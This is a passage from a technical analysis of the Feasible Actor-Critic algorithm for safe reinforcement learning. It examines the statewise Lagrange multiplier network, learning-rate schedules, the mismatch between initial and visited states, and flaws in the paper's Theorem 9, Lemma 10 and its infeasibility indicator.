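A negative multiplier would turn the penalty into a reward. At λ(s) = −0.5, every extra unit of cost would lower the policy's loss by half a unit, and the policy would learn to steer the car towards the obstacle. So FAC has to keep λ(s) at zero or above.

The paper does not specify a way to keep the multiplier nonnegative. Its hyperparameter table lists a linear output layer for FAC's networks, with no separate entry for the multiplier, and a linear output can be negative. The pseudocode contains no clipping either. If a state has a predicted cost of 2 and the limit is 10, the excess is −8 at every update, and the printed equations would let the multiplier fall below zero.

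Later implementations use softplus, the function ln(1 + eᶻ), which maps any raw output z to a positive number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use it for FAC in *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for simulated driving, as does the version of FAC compared in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a follow-up from the group behind FAC, lists softplus for the multiplier network and linear outputs for the others. The "linear" entry in FAC's table may therefore describe only the critics and the policy. In that case, softplus would be the most likely choice in the original too, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

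The table gives the starting multiplier for a single-multiplier baseline as "0.268(softplus(0))". Softplus of 0 is 0.693, so anyone reproducing the baseline has to guess whether to start from 0.268 or 0.693.

Softplus makes multipliers near zero slow to respond to new violations, as did the exponential that Bohez and colleagues used. Its slope at an output of λ is 1 − e^(−λ). At λ = 0.69 the slope is about 0.5, but at λ = 0.01 it is only about 0.01, so the multiplier responds at about 1% of full strength. FAC's optimiser, Adam, partly compensates by dividing each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. But all states share those weights, so large gradients from other states can still outweigh the small one.

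### Why the multiplier starts late

Ma and colleagues delay training the multiplier network until the cost critic's predictions are close to the limit. An earlier version of the paper used a slightly stricter rule, delaying training until the predictions exceeded the limit. Neither version defines "close" or specifies which states to measure it over.

They introduce the delay to reduce oscillation, in place of the PID controller (a method from control theory) that others had used to steady a single multiplier. The delay probably also keeps the multipliers from falling too far early in training. A newly initialised cost critic typically predicts values near zero everywhere, whatever the policy does. With d = 10, every state then appears to have a slack of about 10, so each update would push the multipliers down. By the time the critic had learned the real costs, a softplus multiplier could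 be stuck in its flat region, and a linear one could be far below zero.

The multiplier stays in the policy's loss during the delay. Until the multiplier network starts training, its untrained output still scales the cost term, so its initial weights matter more than usual.

### How fast does each network learn?

Dual ascent is less likely to overshoot if the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. FAC's nominal learning rates appear to be set the other way around, starting at 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the multiplier and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the policy.

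The update intervals make up for this at first. In the speed-limit tasks, the policy learns at every second gradient step and the multiplier at every sixth. In the obstacle tasks, the intervals are 4 and 12. Either way, the policy gets three updates for each update of the multiplier. Dividing each learning rate by its interval gives a rough speed per gradient step, shown here for the speed-limit tasks in units of 10⁻⁶:

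| Network | Learning rate, start → end | Interval | Speed at start | Speed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 80 → 1 | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| Policy | 30 → 1 | 2 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier | 50 → 5 | 6 | 8.3 | 0.83 |

The multiplier network starts out moving at about 56% of the policy's speed. All learning rates decline linearly during training, but the policy's falls by a factor of 30 and the multiplier's by only a factor of 10, so the multiplier network ends up moving about 1.7 times as fast as the policy. If all the rates decline over the same period, it becomes faster than the policy after about 95% of training. The ratios are the same in the obstacle tasks because both update intervals double.

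These speeds are only a rough guide. With Adam, the learning rate is a fair measure of how far each weight moves, but the same movement can change one network's output much more than another's.

Even so, the pattern conflicts with the theory that the same group later used. In the convergence proof in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The ratio of the multiplier's learning rate to the policy's shrinks to zero in that proof, whereas it grows in FAC. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reuses FAC's multiplier network with a different constraint, and it also assumes that the multiplier's rate is much smaller than the policy's.

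Other implementations use a much slower multiplier. *SafeRL-Kit* builds FAC on TD3, another off-policy learner, with learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy and 10⁻⁵ for the multiplier, and update intervals of 2 and 12. Per gradient step, its policy moves 180 times as fast as its multiplier network, compared with 1.8 times at the start of training in the original. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses an on-policy learner and keeps the policy's learning rate at six times the multiplier's throughout training. The multiplier behind a benchmark result for "FAC" may therefore behave quite differently from the one that Ma and colleagues trained.

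Ma and colleagues say that the intervals and the late start made training much more stable. Their experiments compare FAC with other algorithms but not with versions of FAC that lack one of these features, so the contribution of each is unknown. They acknowledge that FAC still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

At every gradient step, each target network weight moves 0.5% of the way towards the matching weight in the current network, so closing half of a fixed gap takes about 140 steps. Unlike the critics and the policy, the multiplier network has no target copy, so any jump in λ(s) affects the policy's next update without smoothing.

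### From a 10% rate to a limit of 10

All these updates depend on d, which must be on the same scale as the cost critic's predictions. Ma and colleagues convert the 10% of unsafe steps tolerated in the obstacle tasks into a discounted sum by assuming that unsafe steps occur uniformly in time.

Let d_rate be the tolerated share of unsafe steps. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, every step then has an expected cost of d_rate. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted total is a geometric series:

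d = d_rate (1 + γ_C + γ_C² + … + γ_C^(N−1)) = d_rate (1 − γ_C^N) / (1 − γ_C).

With N = 1,000 and γ_C = 0.99, γ_C^N is about 0.00004 and makes almost no difference. What remains is

d ≈ d_rate / (1 − γ_C) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

*SafeRL-Kit* sets a cost limit of 0.1 with the same discount factor, which by the formula corresponds to one unsafe step in a thousand.

Episodes with the same unsafe rate can have very different discounted costs, depending on when the unsafe steps occur. Suppose 100 of an episode's 1,000 steps are unsafe, a rate of 10%. If they are evenly spread, the discounted cost from the first state is about 10. If they all come at the beginning, it is 63.4, more than six times the limit, and if they all come at the end, it is about 0.007.

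The assumption becomes unnecessary if the limit holds in every state that the policy visits. The expected cost of step t is the expected value of v_C(s_t) − γ_C v_C(s_{t+1}), that is, the future cost before the step minus the discounted future cost after it. Adding this up over the episode gives

expected unsafe steps = E[v_C(s₀) + (1 − γ_C)(v_C(s₁) + … + v_C(s_{N−1})) − γ_C v_C(s_N)].

If no v_C exceeds 10, the total cost is at most 10 + 0.01 × 999 × 10 = 109.9, or about 11% of 1,000 steps. This bound holds regardless of when the costs occur, and it approaches 10% as episodes get longer. A limit that applies only to the first state doesn't guarantee it.

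## Should the multiplier be trained on initial states or visited states?

FAC's constraint applies to feasible initial states, but its multiplier network trains on the replay buffer, which consists almost entirely of later states. If every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps, only about 500 of the 500,000 stored transitions begin in an initial state, and about 77% of batches contain none. Ma and colleagues derive their loss from a theorem about initial states, then average it over the buffer without discussing the change. Averaging over the buffer affects which states the limit applies to and how heavily cost is weighted later in an episode.

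### From a sum to an expectation

With one constraint for each feasible initial state, the standard Lagrangian has one penalty term per state:

L_sum(π, λ) = −E[v(s)] + Σ λ(s) (v_C(s) − d).

A learning algorithm can't compute this sum, because a continuous task has infinitely many states and the feasible ones aren't known in advance. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the sum with an average over initial states, which the algorithm can sample. This gives the statewise Lagrangian, L(π, λ) = E[−v(s) + λ(s) (v_C(s) − d)].

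Their Theorem 7 justifies this step. If an optimal policy and an optimal multiplier function exist for L, then according to the theorem that policy also solves the original problem. To see why, write d₀(s) for the probability, or probability density, that an episode begins in s. Averaging multiplies each state's penalty by d₀(s), as if the constraint were

d₀(s) (v_C(s) − d) ≤ 0.

For every possible initial state, d₀(s) is positive, so dividing the condition by d₀(s) gives v_C(s) ≤ d. For all other states, the condition is 0 ≤ 0, which always holds, so the same policies satisfy both versions.

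The multipliers do change. A state's multiplier in the average equals its multiplier in the sum divided by d₀(s). In the example where states A and B each begin half of all episodes, the multipliers are 5 and 1 in the sum but 10 and 2 in the average. If A began only one episode in a hundred, its multiplier in the sum would be 0.1, because extra reward in A would barely affect the mean, but its multiplier in the average would still be 10. The average is therefore easier for a network to learn, since λ(s) depends on the trade-off between reward and cost in s and not on how often episodes begin there.

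The proof has two gaps. It compares the constraints of the two problems but only assumes that the Lagrangian finds the constrained optimum. It also covers only feasible states. If some episodes begin in infeasible states, raising the multipliers there generally increases L without bound, so no optimal multiplier function exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

### How density affects learning

Density has no effect on which policies satisfy the constraints, but it does affect how quickly dual ascent finds one. Suppose episodes begin in A with probability p, and the algorithm stores a separate multiplier for each state. The agent in A picks x = 20 − λ, so its cost exceeds the limit of 10 by 10 − λ. On average, one update is

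λ ← λ + α p (10 − λ),

which multiplies the excess by 1 − αp. With a step size of α = 0.5, reducing the excess from 10 to 1 takes the following number of expected updates:

| Probability of A | Final multiplier of A | Excess left after one update | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 75% | about 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 95% | about 45 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.5% | about 460 |

Rare states eventually get the correct multiplier, but they may spend most of training without it. With the original sum, updates in rare states can instead be too large. An update with step size α has the same effect on a single state as an update with step size α/p would have under the average. At p = 0.01, each update would multiply the excess by −49, and the multiplier would diverge.

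One could also speed up learning by sampling dangerous states more often when updating the multiplier, because any positive rescaling leaves the constraints unchanged. This would not change the final result if the multipliers are stored separately.

With a network, density can change the result as well as the speed. In the extreme case, the network outputs the same λ for A and B, and training settles where the average excess is zero, at λ = 2 + 8p. At p = 0.5 this is the familiar value of 6. At p = 0.01 it is 2.08, and the agent in A incurs a cost of 17.92, almost 8 above the limit. A more flexible network should come closer to separate multipliers, but where it can't fit every state, the common states have more influence.

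A single multiplier depends on the initial-state distribution by design. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the best achievable reward under an expectation constraint as a function of that distribution. A change in the distribution can also make a policy break the limit. At λ = 6, the cost is 14 in A and 6 in B, so if the share of episodes starting in A rose from 50% to 60%, the mean cost would rise from 10 to 10.8. A policy that meets the limit in both states meets it however the starts are divided between them.

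### A cap on the multiplier for infeasible starts

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL) deals with infeasible initial states explicitly. Its constraint limits the worst future violation instead of the summed cost. The policy should maximise reward subject to this constraint when the initial state is feasible, and ignore reward and minimise the worst violation when it is not.

Writing down that Lagrangian requires knowing which states are feasible, so RCRL instead uses an average over initial states, as FAC does, and caps every multiplier at λ_max. By Proposition 4.2, if both Lagrangians have a unique optimal solution, the policy from the capped version approaches the policy from the original one as the cap rises. In an infeasible state, the multiplier reaches the cap, and with a high enough cap the violation outweighs the reward.

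The proof splits the average into feasible and infeasible initial states and optimises the two parts independently, on the grounds that the policy chooses its action separately in each state. But the value of an initial state also depends on actions in later states, and episodes from both groups may visit the same later states. The split is clearly valid only when there is no such overlap.

### How much should cost weigh later in an episode?

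The same sharing of later states matters for FAC. Its policy has to act in every state, so it needs a weight on cost in later states as well as initial ones. The initial-state Lagrangian determines that weight, which can be derived using the policy gradient theorem, a standard formula for how a policy's value changes with its action probabilities.

Let ρ(s|s₀) be the discounted number of visits to s in an episode that begins in s₀, also called the occupancy of s:

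ρ(s|s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s | s₀).

By the theorem, the gradient of v_C(s₀) is

∇v_C(s₀) = Σ_s ρ(s|s₀) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q_C(s, a).

The gradient of v(s₀) has the same form, with Q in place of Q_C. The occupancies are identical because FAC uses the same discount factor for reward and cost. Leaving out the bonus for randomness and inserting both gradients into L gives

∇L = Σ_s m(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) [−Q(s, a) + λ̄(s) Q_C(s, a)],

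where

m(s) = Σ_{s₀} d₀(s₀) ρ(s|s₀)  and  λ̄(s) = Σ_{s₀} d₀(s₀) ρ(s|s₀) λ(s₀) / m(s).

The weight on cost in a later state s, λ̄(s), is therefore an average of the multipliers of the initial states that lead to s. An initial state counts more if it leads to s more often or sooner.

Suppose A and B, with multipliers 10 and 2, both lead to the same junction. If they lead there equally often and in the same number of steps, the weight on cost at the junction is the average of the two multipliers, 6. If the route from B takes 69 steps longer, B counts only half as much as A, because discounting multiplies its contribution by 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.5. The weight then rises to about 7.3.

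FAC's update also runs over visited states, which is appropriate because ∇L has a term for each of them. But FAC uses λ(s), the later state's own multiplier, instead of λ̄(s), and the two can differ widely. If the future cost at the junction is below the limit, dual ascent lowers the junction's multiplier to zero, even if episodes from A are over the limit and the agent therefore needs to be careful at the junction.

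### A feasible start that stays over the limit

This difference can leave a feasible initial state unsafe. Suppose every episode is short enough to ignore discounting and begins with an unavoidable cost of 6. The agent then reaches the junction, where it picks x at a cost of x and a reward of 20x − x²/2. The future cost is 6 + x from the start and x from the junction. With a limit of 10, the best choice is x = 4.

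Under the initial-state Lagrangian, the multiplier for the start state sets the weight on cost at the junction. It rises to 16, so the agent picks x = 20 − 16 = 4. FAC instead trains a multiplier for the junction as if an episode had begun there. That multiplier settles at 10, so the agent picks x = 10, and the future cost from the start is 16.

| | Initial-state Lagrangian | FAC's update |
|---|---|---|
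| Weight on cost at the junction | 16 | 10 |
| Future cost from the junction | 4 | 10 |
| Future cost from the start | 10 | 16 |
| Multiplier at the start | 16 | grows without bound |

In FAC's update, the start state's multiplier affects only the action taken there, where the agent has no choice. The multiplier therefore keeps growing without reducing the cost, and Ma and colleagues' criterion would wrongly classify the start state as infeasible.

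This calculation assumes exact critics and a separately stored multiplier for each state. As the multiplier grows at the start, a network might also raise it at the junction, which would help here, but only by accident. Real tasks usually let the agent reduce its cost at many points, so the error may be smaller. FAC's experiments can't show how large the error is, because they don't include a version trained on initial states.

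Averaging over visited states does not cause the failure by itself. If the policy followed the full gradient of that average, the weight on cost at the junction would include the multipliers of every earlier state that leads there. FAC omits their contribution because it holds the critics fixed when it updates the policy, so the update accounts for an action's effect on the value of the current state but not on the values of earlier states.

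### The same shortcut without constraints

This shortcut is common in ordinary off-policy learning. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) calls it a semi-gradient. The paper distinguishes an objective that averages value over initial states from one that averages it over the states the data-collecting policy visits. For both objectives, the true gradient weights each state partly by its own importance and partly by the importance of the states that lead to it. The semi-gradient drops the second part.

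They also explain why this often does little harm. If a policy network is flexible enough to choose the best action in every state separately, reweighting the states does not change the solution, though it may change the speed of learning. The weights matter when the policy has to treat different states alike. Graves and colleagues prove that the semi-gradient converges to a suboptimal policy in an example with three states, two of which give the policy the same input.

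Their reassurance doesn't apply to FAC, because they consider a single value function. Multiplying a state's whole term by a different m(s) scales reward and cost equally, so the best action stays the same. But replacing λ̄(s) with λ(s) changes the balance between reward and cost, so even a perfectly flexible policy would choose a different action.

Their correction could be adapted, however. It passes weight forward from each state to its successors:

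m(s′) = d₀(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) m(s),

where P is the transition probability. Running the same recursion with d₀(s′)λ(s′) as the first term gives the numerator of λ̄(s′), and dividing the result by m(s′) gives the weight on cost. Estimating such quantities from replayed data is difficult. Graves and colleagues warn that estimates based on products of probability ratios can vary greatly, and that ratios from older policies introduce bias.

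A simpler option would be to store the first state s₀ of the episode with each transition and weight cost by λ(s₀) instead of λ(s). This would give the correct average if the data is fresh and later steps are discounted by γᵗ. The multiplier network could train on a small, separate buffer of initial states.

### Is the limit the same at every state?

The junction example illustrates a known complication of constrained problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every later state it reaches. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses an example by Haviv in which this fails under a constraint, because arriving in a state differs from starting there. According to the paper, the policy remains optimal for a modified constraint. An agent that reaches the junction after incurring a cost of 6 can incur only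 4 more, whereas an agent that starts there can incur 10. FAC applies the limit of 10 in both cases.

When the limit is zero and costs are never negative, constraining the initial states also constrains every state visited later. If the expected future cost from the start is zero, it is also zero from every later state the policy can reach. RCRL's constraint has the same property, because a path without violations has none in its later part. The mismatch therefore affects FAC's obstacle tasks, where the limit is 10, more than methods that allow no violations.

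When the limit is positive, a constraint on visited states is useful because it prevents a policy from postponing its unsafe steps and bounds their share over a long episode. Ma and colleagues also use the multiplier mid-episode to judge whether the robot is in danger, and a network trained only on initial states would have to extrapolate to those situations.

A constraint on every visited state may be impossible to meet. For example, an initial state may have a 10% chance of leading to unavoidable harm at every later step, which puts its expected cost exactly at the limit of 10. This meets a constraint on initial states, but a constraint on visited states also applies after the bad outcome, when no policy can meet it.

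Infeasible starts can raise the average multiplier sharply. Suppose A, B and an infeasible start all lead to the junction equally often and equally fast, and the infeasible start's multiplier has reached a cap of 100. The average at the junction is then (10 + 2 + 100)/3, or about 37, and a higher cap would raise it further. The agent would become extremely cautious there because of episodes it cannot make safe. FAC avoids this by using the junction's own multiplier, except where its network fails to distinguish the junction from the infeasible start.

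### What other methods do

Other methods also define the constraint over initial states but train on visited ones. Ma and colleagues repeat the density argument in their follow-up on zero-violation policies, which introduces the safe set actor-critic. Zhang and colleagues define the constraint of their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, over possible initial states.

| Method | States in the stated constraint | States that train the multiplier |
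|---|---|---|
| Bohez and colleagues | Visited states | Replay buffer |
| FAC | Feasible initial states | Replay buffer |
| Safe set actor-critic | Initial states | Replay buffer |
| RCRL, off-policy | Feasible initial states | Replay buffer |
| RCRL, on-policy | Feasible initial states | Latest trajectories |
| SAC-ALaM | Initial states | Replay buffer |

In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang and colleagues also present FAC's Lagrangian as a rescaling of the constraints over initial states. Only Bohez and colleagues state the constraint for the states they train on.

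The mismatch is less serious for the safe set actor-critic, because its constraint concerns only the next step. Whether the constraint holds in s depends only on the action taken there, so λ(s) is the right weight. Training on visited states is also necessary, because a one-step constraint imposed only on initial states would not protect the agent after the first step.

RCRL narrows the gap between initial and visited states by starting episodes in many different states. Its simulated quadrotor must stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, but training episodes begin anywhere from 0.25 to 1.75, with varied speeds and tilts. Many of the states in the middle of an episode are therefore also possible initial states. The wide range of starts also helps because, if the initial states include every feasible state, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe from all of them. Neither benefit applies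 to a robot that always starts from the same position.

RCRL's two main results average over different state distributions. Proposition 4.2 uses the initial distribution, while the convergence proof treats gradients from previously sampled states as samples of the Lagrangian's gradient. The two results therefore concern different Lagrangians unless the initial states and the sampled states have the same distribution.

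### Old data and rare states

A replay buffer contains states that earlier policies visited, including some that the current policy never reaches. The mixture of states is therefore out of date, though the predicted costs need not be, because FAC evaluates the states with actions from the current policy. Keeping old states protects against forgetting, but it also means that an infeasible state from an early crash continues to raise its multiplier until it leaves the buffer.

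Rare states have little influence even while they remain in the buffer. A batch of 256 includes any particular transition about once in 1,950 updates, or about once in 23,000 gradient steps in the obstacle tasks, where the multiplier is updated every twelfth step. The multiplier for a dangerous situation that occurred only a few times must therefore be learned mostly from similar states.

On-policy sampling removes old states from the training data, but the mismatch between initial and visited states remains. The on-policy version of RCRL collects 8,000 steps for each update, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If all episodes run to full length, eight of the states in the batch are initial states, or 0.1%, the same share as in FAC's buffer. The loss still weights each visited state by its own multiplier. Discarding old data also removes the protection it gives against forgetting.

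The training states can keep changing, as in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), where the multiplier network trains on an online buffer while a real robot collects data. A person occasionally takes over from the robot, and the constraint keeps the policy close to the person's actions, allowing more deviation where those actions vary more. As in the safe set actor-critic, the constraint in each state concerns the action taken there, so a multiplier for each visited state is appropriate.

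*BEE* (2026), which also learns from human corrections, reports that during training such a multiplier stays near zero where the policy already agrees with the corrected action and is large where the constraint is active. The violation rate levels off well above zero because new corrections keep adding states in which the policy deviates, and the multiplier has to rise again in each of them.

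## What do the theorems prove about safety and reward?

Ma and colleagues compare the statewise constraint with the expectation constraint in two theorems. Theorem 8, on safety, is correct, but Theorem 9, on reward, is false because its proof relies on a lemma that reverses a standard result. Corollary 6 is the basis for using the multiplier to recognise infeasible states.

Both theorems compare the ideal solutions of problems with constraints on initial states. They don't cover FAC's actual update, which uses visited states, and they don't show that training converges. The abstract's claim that the policy "ensures safety for each feasible state" is therefore stronger than what the theorems prove.

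### Safe from every start means safe on average

Suppose that every possible initial state is feasible and that a policy meets the cost limit from each of them. According to Theorem 8, the policy then also meets the expectation constraint. The proof takes one line, because the expected cost is an average of the costs from the initial states:

C(π) = Σ d₀(s) v_C(s) ≤ Σ d₀(s) d = d.

The converse is false. In the example with states A and B, the policy for a single multiplier of 6 has a mean cost of 10 but a cost of 14 in A.

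The theorem applies only when every initial state is feasible. Suppose half of all episodes begin in B and the other half begin in a state whose only action has a cost of 12. The statewise constraint does not apply to the infeasible state, and it allows a cost of 10 in B. The mean cost can then be 11, which violates the expectation constraint.

### Can the stricter constraint earn more reward?

If all initial states are feasible, Theorem 8 also settles the question of reward. As in the example with A and B, the stricter constraint can't raise the best return:

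J*_stw ≤ J*_exp.

In that example, the two returns were 110 and 118.

Theorem 9 has the inequality the other way round, J*_stw ≥ J*_exp, under these assumptions:

- The feasible initial states form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The policies form one too.
- The return v(s) is concave in the state and the policy, and the cost v_C(s) is convex in them. The graph of a convex function never rises above a straight line between two of its points, and the graph of a concave function never falls below one.
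- For the comparison of returns, Slater's condition holds: from each state, some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

If every initial state is feasible, both inequalities can hold only if the two returns are equal. They are equal, for example, when the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit from every state, but the assumptions of Theorem 9 don't guarantee equality.

Two isolated states, such as A and B, are not a convex set, so the counterexample is a different one-step task. Its initial state s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent picks a number a ≥ 0, which earns a reward of a and incurs a cost of a² + s², and the cost limit is 2. Suppose first that a policy is a single number a, used in every state, so that the task meets all the assumptions. The statewise constraint is tightest at s = 1, where it requires a² + 1 ≤ 2, so the best return is 1. The mean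 of s² is 1/3, so the expectation constraint only requires a² + 1/3 ≤ 2, and the best return is about 1.29.

The gap in mean return is smaller if the agent can pick a different action in each state. The best statewise policy is then a = √(2 − s²), which has a mean return of about 1.285, compared with 1.291 under the expectation constraint.

Ma and colleagues concede that their assumptions "may be a little strong", but argue that separate multipliers add flexibility and so lead to a better Lagrangian and better policies. The multipliers do add flexibility, but to the wrong side. The policy tries to lower the Lagrangian and the multipliers try to raise it. A multiplier function λ(s) can always be constant, in which case the statewise Lagrangian equals the ordinary one. Its maximum over all functions λ(s) is therefore at least as high as its maximum over constants:

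L*_stw ≥ L*_exp.

This holds with or without convexity. The Lagrangian contains the negative return, so a higher optimal value means less reward. For A and B, the optimal value is −110 with separate multipliers and −118 with a single multiplier.

Infeasible starts are the exception, because the statewise problem can then have the higher optimum. When half of all episodes begin in the state that always costs 12, the expectation constraint limits the cost in B to 8, for a reward of 64, while the statewise constraint allows a cost of 10, for a reward of 70. The statewise optimum is higher only because the statewise constraint excludes the infeasible state's cost, and the proof of Theorem 9 does not use this fact.

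So if every initial state is feasible and both methods meet their constraints, FAC can get more reward than a single-multiplier method only when the single-multiplier method has not reached its optimum. The cause could be unstable training, a weaker base algorithm or poor tuning, but not the statewise constraint.

### The error in Lemma 10

The proof of Theorem 9 first fixes an initial state and a multiplier, then finds the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all policies:

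G(λ, s) = min over π of [−v(s) + λ (v_C(s) − d)].

Lemma 10 is meant to show how G varies with s. It states that if f(x, y) is jointly convex in x and y, then minimising over y gives a concave function of x. The standard result is that the minimum is a convex function of x.

If f(x, y) = x² + y², the minimum over y is at y = 0 for every x, which leaves g(x) = x². g equals 1 at x = −1 and x = 1 but 0 at x = 0, where a concave function with the same endpoint values would have to be at least 1.

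Ma and colleagues cite a textbook by Bertsekas for the lemma. Bertsekas's course summary on MIT OpenCourseWare states the result with the word "convex", as do Stanford University's *Convex functions* lecture slides, which use almost the same wording as Lemma 10.

The mistake may come from a similar fact in the same course summary, that the dual function is concave in the multiplier λ. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and the minimum of straight lines is concave. But the proof needs G to be concave in the state.

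With s̄ for the mean initial state, the proof runs as follows:

L*_exp ≥ max_λ G(λ, s̄) ≥ E[max_λ G(λ, s)] ≥ L*_stw.

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average point. The second step would follow from the same inequality if the maximum of G over λ were concave in s, but that maximum is convex, so the second inequality is reversed. L*_exp and the average over states are then both at least max_λ G(λ, s̄), which doesn't show which of them is larger.

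The one-step task shows the failure in numbers. Here the agent can choose its action separately in each state:

| Term in the proof | Value |
|---|---|
| L*_exp | −1.291 |
| max_λ G(λ, s̄), at s̄ = 0.5 | −1.323 |
| E[max_λ G(λ, s)] | −1.285 |
| L*_stw | −1.285 |

The proof requires these values never to increase from one row to the next, but they rise from the second row to the third.

The last step also has a gap, because it assumes that the policy can be optimised separately for each initial state. Ma and colleagues justify this by assuming a policy with "infinite fitting power". But if two initial states lead to the same later state, even a perfectly flexible policy must behave the same way there in both cases. Such a policy also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that v(s) is concave, because it could act well in two states and badly in one between them.

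Even if the lemma were corrected, the theorem would still be false, because the one-step task contradicts its conclusion. The convexity assumptions are also unrealistic. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the return is not concave in the policy's parameters and the parameters that meet the constraint do not form a convex set.

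### Where FAC assumes strong duality

Weak duality means that, for any multipliers, the lowest value of the Lagrangian over policies is at most the negative return of the best policy that meets the constraint. Strong duality means that the two values are equal for the best multipliers, so solving the Lagrangian problem gives the optimal constrained return.

Ma and colleagues rely on strong duality twice. They use it to justify complementary slackness, the rule that a state's multiplier is zero if its cost is below the limit. There, they assume strong duality in a footnote "for simplicity" and acknowledge that it may fail in complex environments. In Theorem 9, they derive strong duality from convexity and Slater's condition, and use it to turn a statement about Lagrangians into one about returns.

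*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with a single expectation constraint, strong duality holds under Slater's condition even though reward and cost are not convex functions of the policy. Intuitively, it holds because the achievable pairs of mean reward and cost form a convex set. If a coin toss at the start of each episode decides between two policies, the mean reward and cost are the averages of the two policies' values, and a single policy that randomises its actions can achieve the same averages.

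This argument doesn't carry over directly to statewise constraints. One policy would have to reproduce the mixture's costs from every initial state, which may be impossible when different starts lead to the same later states. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension as a significant challenge. Their convergence proof for SAC-ALaM assumes that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy.

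*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) proves that, under a continuity condition, strong duality holds for each feasible initial state and the optimal multiplier is a function of that state. But it treats each initial state as a separate optimisation problem, so the best policy can differ from one initial state to another, whereas FAC needs a single policy for all of them.

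### Does the multiplier grow without bound at infeasible states?

According to Corollary 6, dual ascent drives λ(s) to infinity if s is infeasible. The proof is that the cost from s exceeds the limit under every policy, so the gradient with respect to λ(s) is always positive.

An infeasible state's multiplier grows without bound if each state has its own multiplier and the cost exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount. With an excess of at least 2 and a step size of 0.01, each update adds at least 0.02, so the multiplier passes 2 within about 100 updates and 20 within about 1,000. The definition of an infeasible state doesn't guarantee a minimum excess, because it only requires the cost to be above the limit for every policy. If the excess shrinks quickly enough as the policy improves, the multiplier can converge to a finite value.

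The argument has a more practical problem when a network outputs the multipliers. The proof uses the gradient for the network's weights, but other states also change those weights, so a positive excess in one state doesn't guarantee that λ rises there. Suppose B and the state that always costs 12 are equally common, and the network gives the same output λ for both. The agent in B picks x = 12 − λ, so its slack is λ − 2. The infeasible state has an excess of 2. The two cancel at λ = 4, where training stops. The multiplier in the infeasible state therefore stays finite, and the one in B is twice its correct value.

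Real networks can usually distinguish states better than this, but their training is also finite. For any fixed weights, a network's output on a bounded set of states is bounded, as Zhang and colleagues note. An infeasible state that rarely appears in the replay buffer may also get too few updates for its multiplier to become clearly larger than those of other states. The multiplier is updated using the cost critic's estimate, so λ(s) can fall in an infeasible state if the critic underestimates the cost there.

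### Reading feasibility from the multiplier

Ma and colleagues classify a state as infeasible if its multiplier is infinite. Trained networks don't output infinity, so in the obstacle tasks the researchers treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite.

The threshold comes from the optimality condition. At the optimum, the gradient of the return balances the gradient of the cost times the multiplier, so the ratio of the two gradients indicates how large the multiplier should be. Ma and colleagues base the threshold on the ratio of the gradients' average sizes.

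However, this ratio estimates a typical finite multiplier rather than the largest one. In states A and B, the reward gradients at the statewise optimum are 10 and 2, and the cost gradients are both 1. The threshold would be 6, but the multiplier in A is 10, so the rule would label A infeasible even though the agent meets the limit there.

Ding and colleagues bound the optimal multiplier for a single constraint. If some policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ, the multiplier is at most the reward lost by switching to that policy, divided by ξ. In A alone, choosing x = 0 loses 150 in reward and leaves a margin of 10, so the multiplier can't exceed 15. If the same loss left a margin of only 0.1, the bound would be 1,500. A feasible state close to the boundary can therefore have a multiplier far above any threshold based on averages.

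Even if every infeasible state had a growing multiplier, Corollary 6 would not imply that every state with a growing multiplier is infeasible. The multiplier also grows at the feasible start before the junction, where FAC's update puts too little weight on later costs.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the indicator with two episodes. In the first, a simulated robot gets close to moving blocks, and the multiplier rises above 2. The robot turns and waits, and the blocks move away. The multiplier then falls to a finite value while the robot passes static obstacles, and to zero on the clear path to the goal. In the second episode, the robot stays out of the supposed infeasible region, and the multiplier falls from a finite value to zero.

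They argue that the cost critic alone could not make these distinctions. A predicted cost above 10 could mean that no policy can meet the limit, or just that the current policy doesn't. The multiplier adds information because it accumulates past violations, so a state that stayed over the limit for most of training has a higher multiplier than one that crossed it recently. But a long violation can also happen because the policy failed to learn, so the multiplier is better evidence of persistent danger than of infeasibility.

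Two selected episodes can't show how often the indicator is right. The emergency braking task could test this properly because its true boundary is known, but Ma and colleagues used it only to examine an expectation constraint. In a later navigation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, FAC's multiplier did not clearly separate hazards from safe areas, and at high speeds it was large almost everywhere.

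*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with FAC, represents the feasible region with a separate feasibility function. Its policy update maximises the return inside that region and minimises the feasibility function outside it, so no multiplier has to reach infinity.

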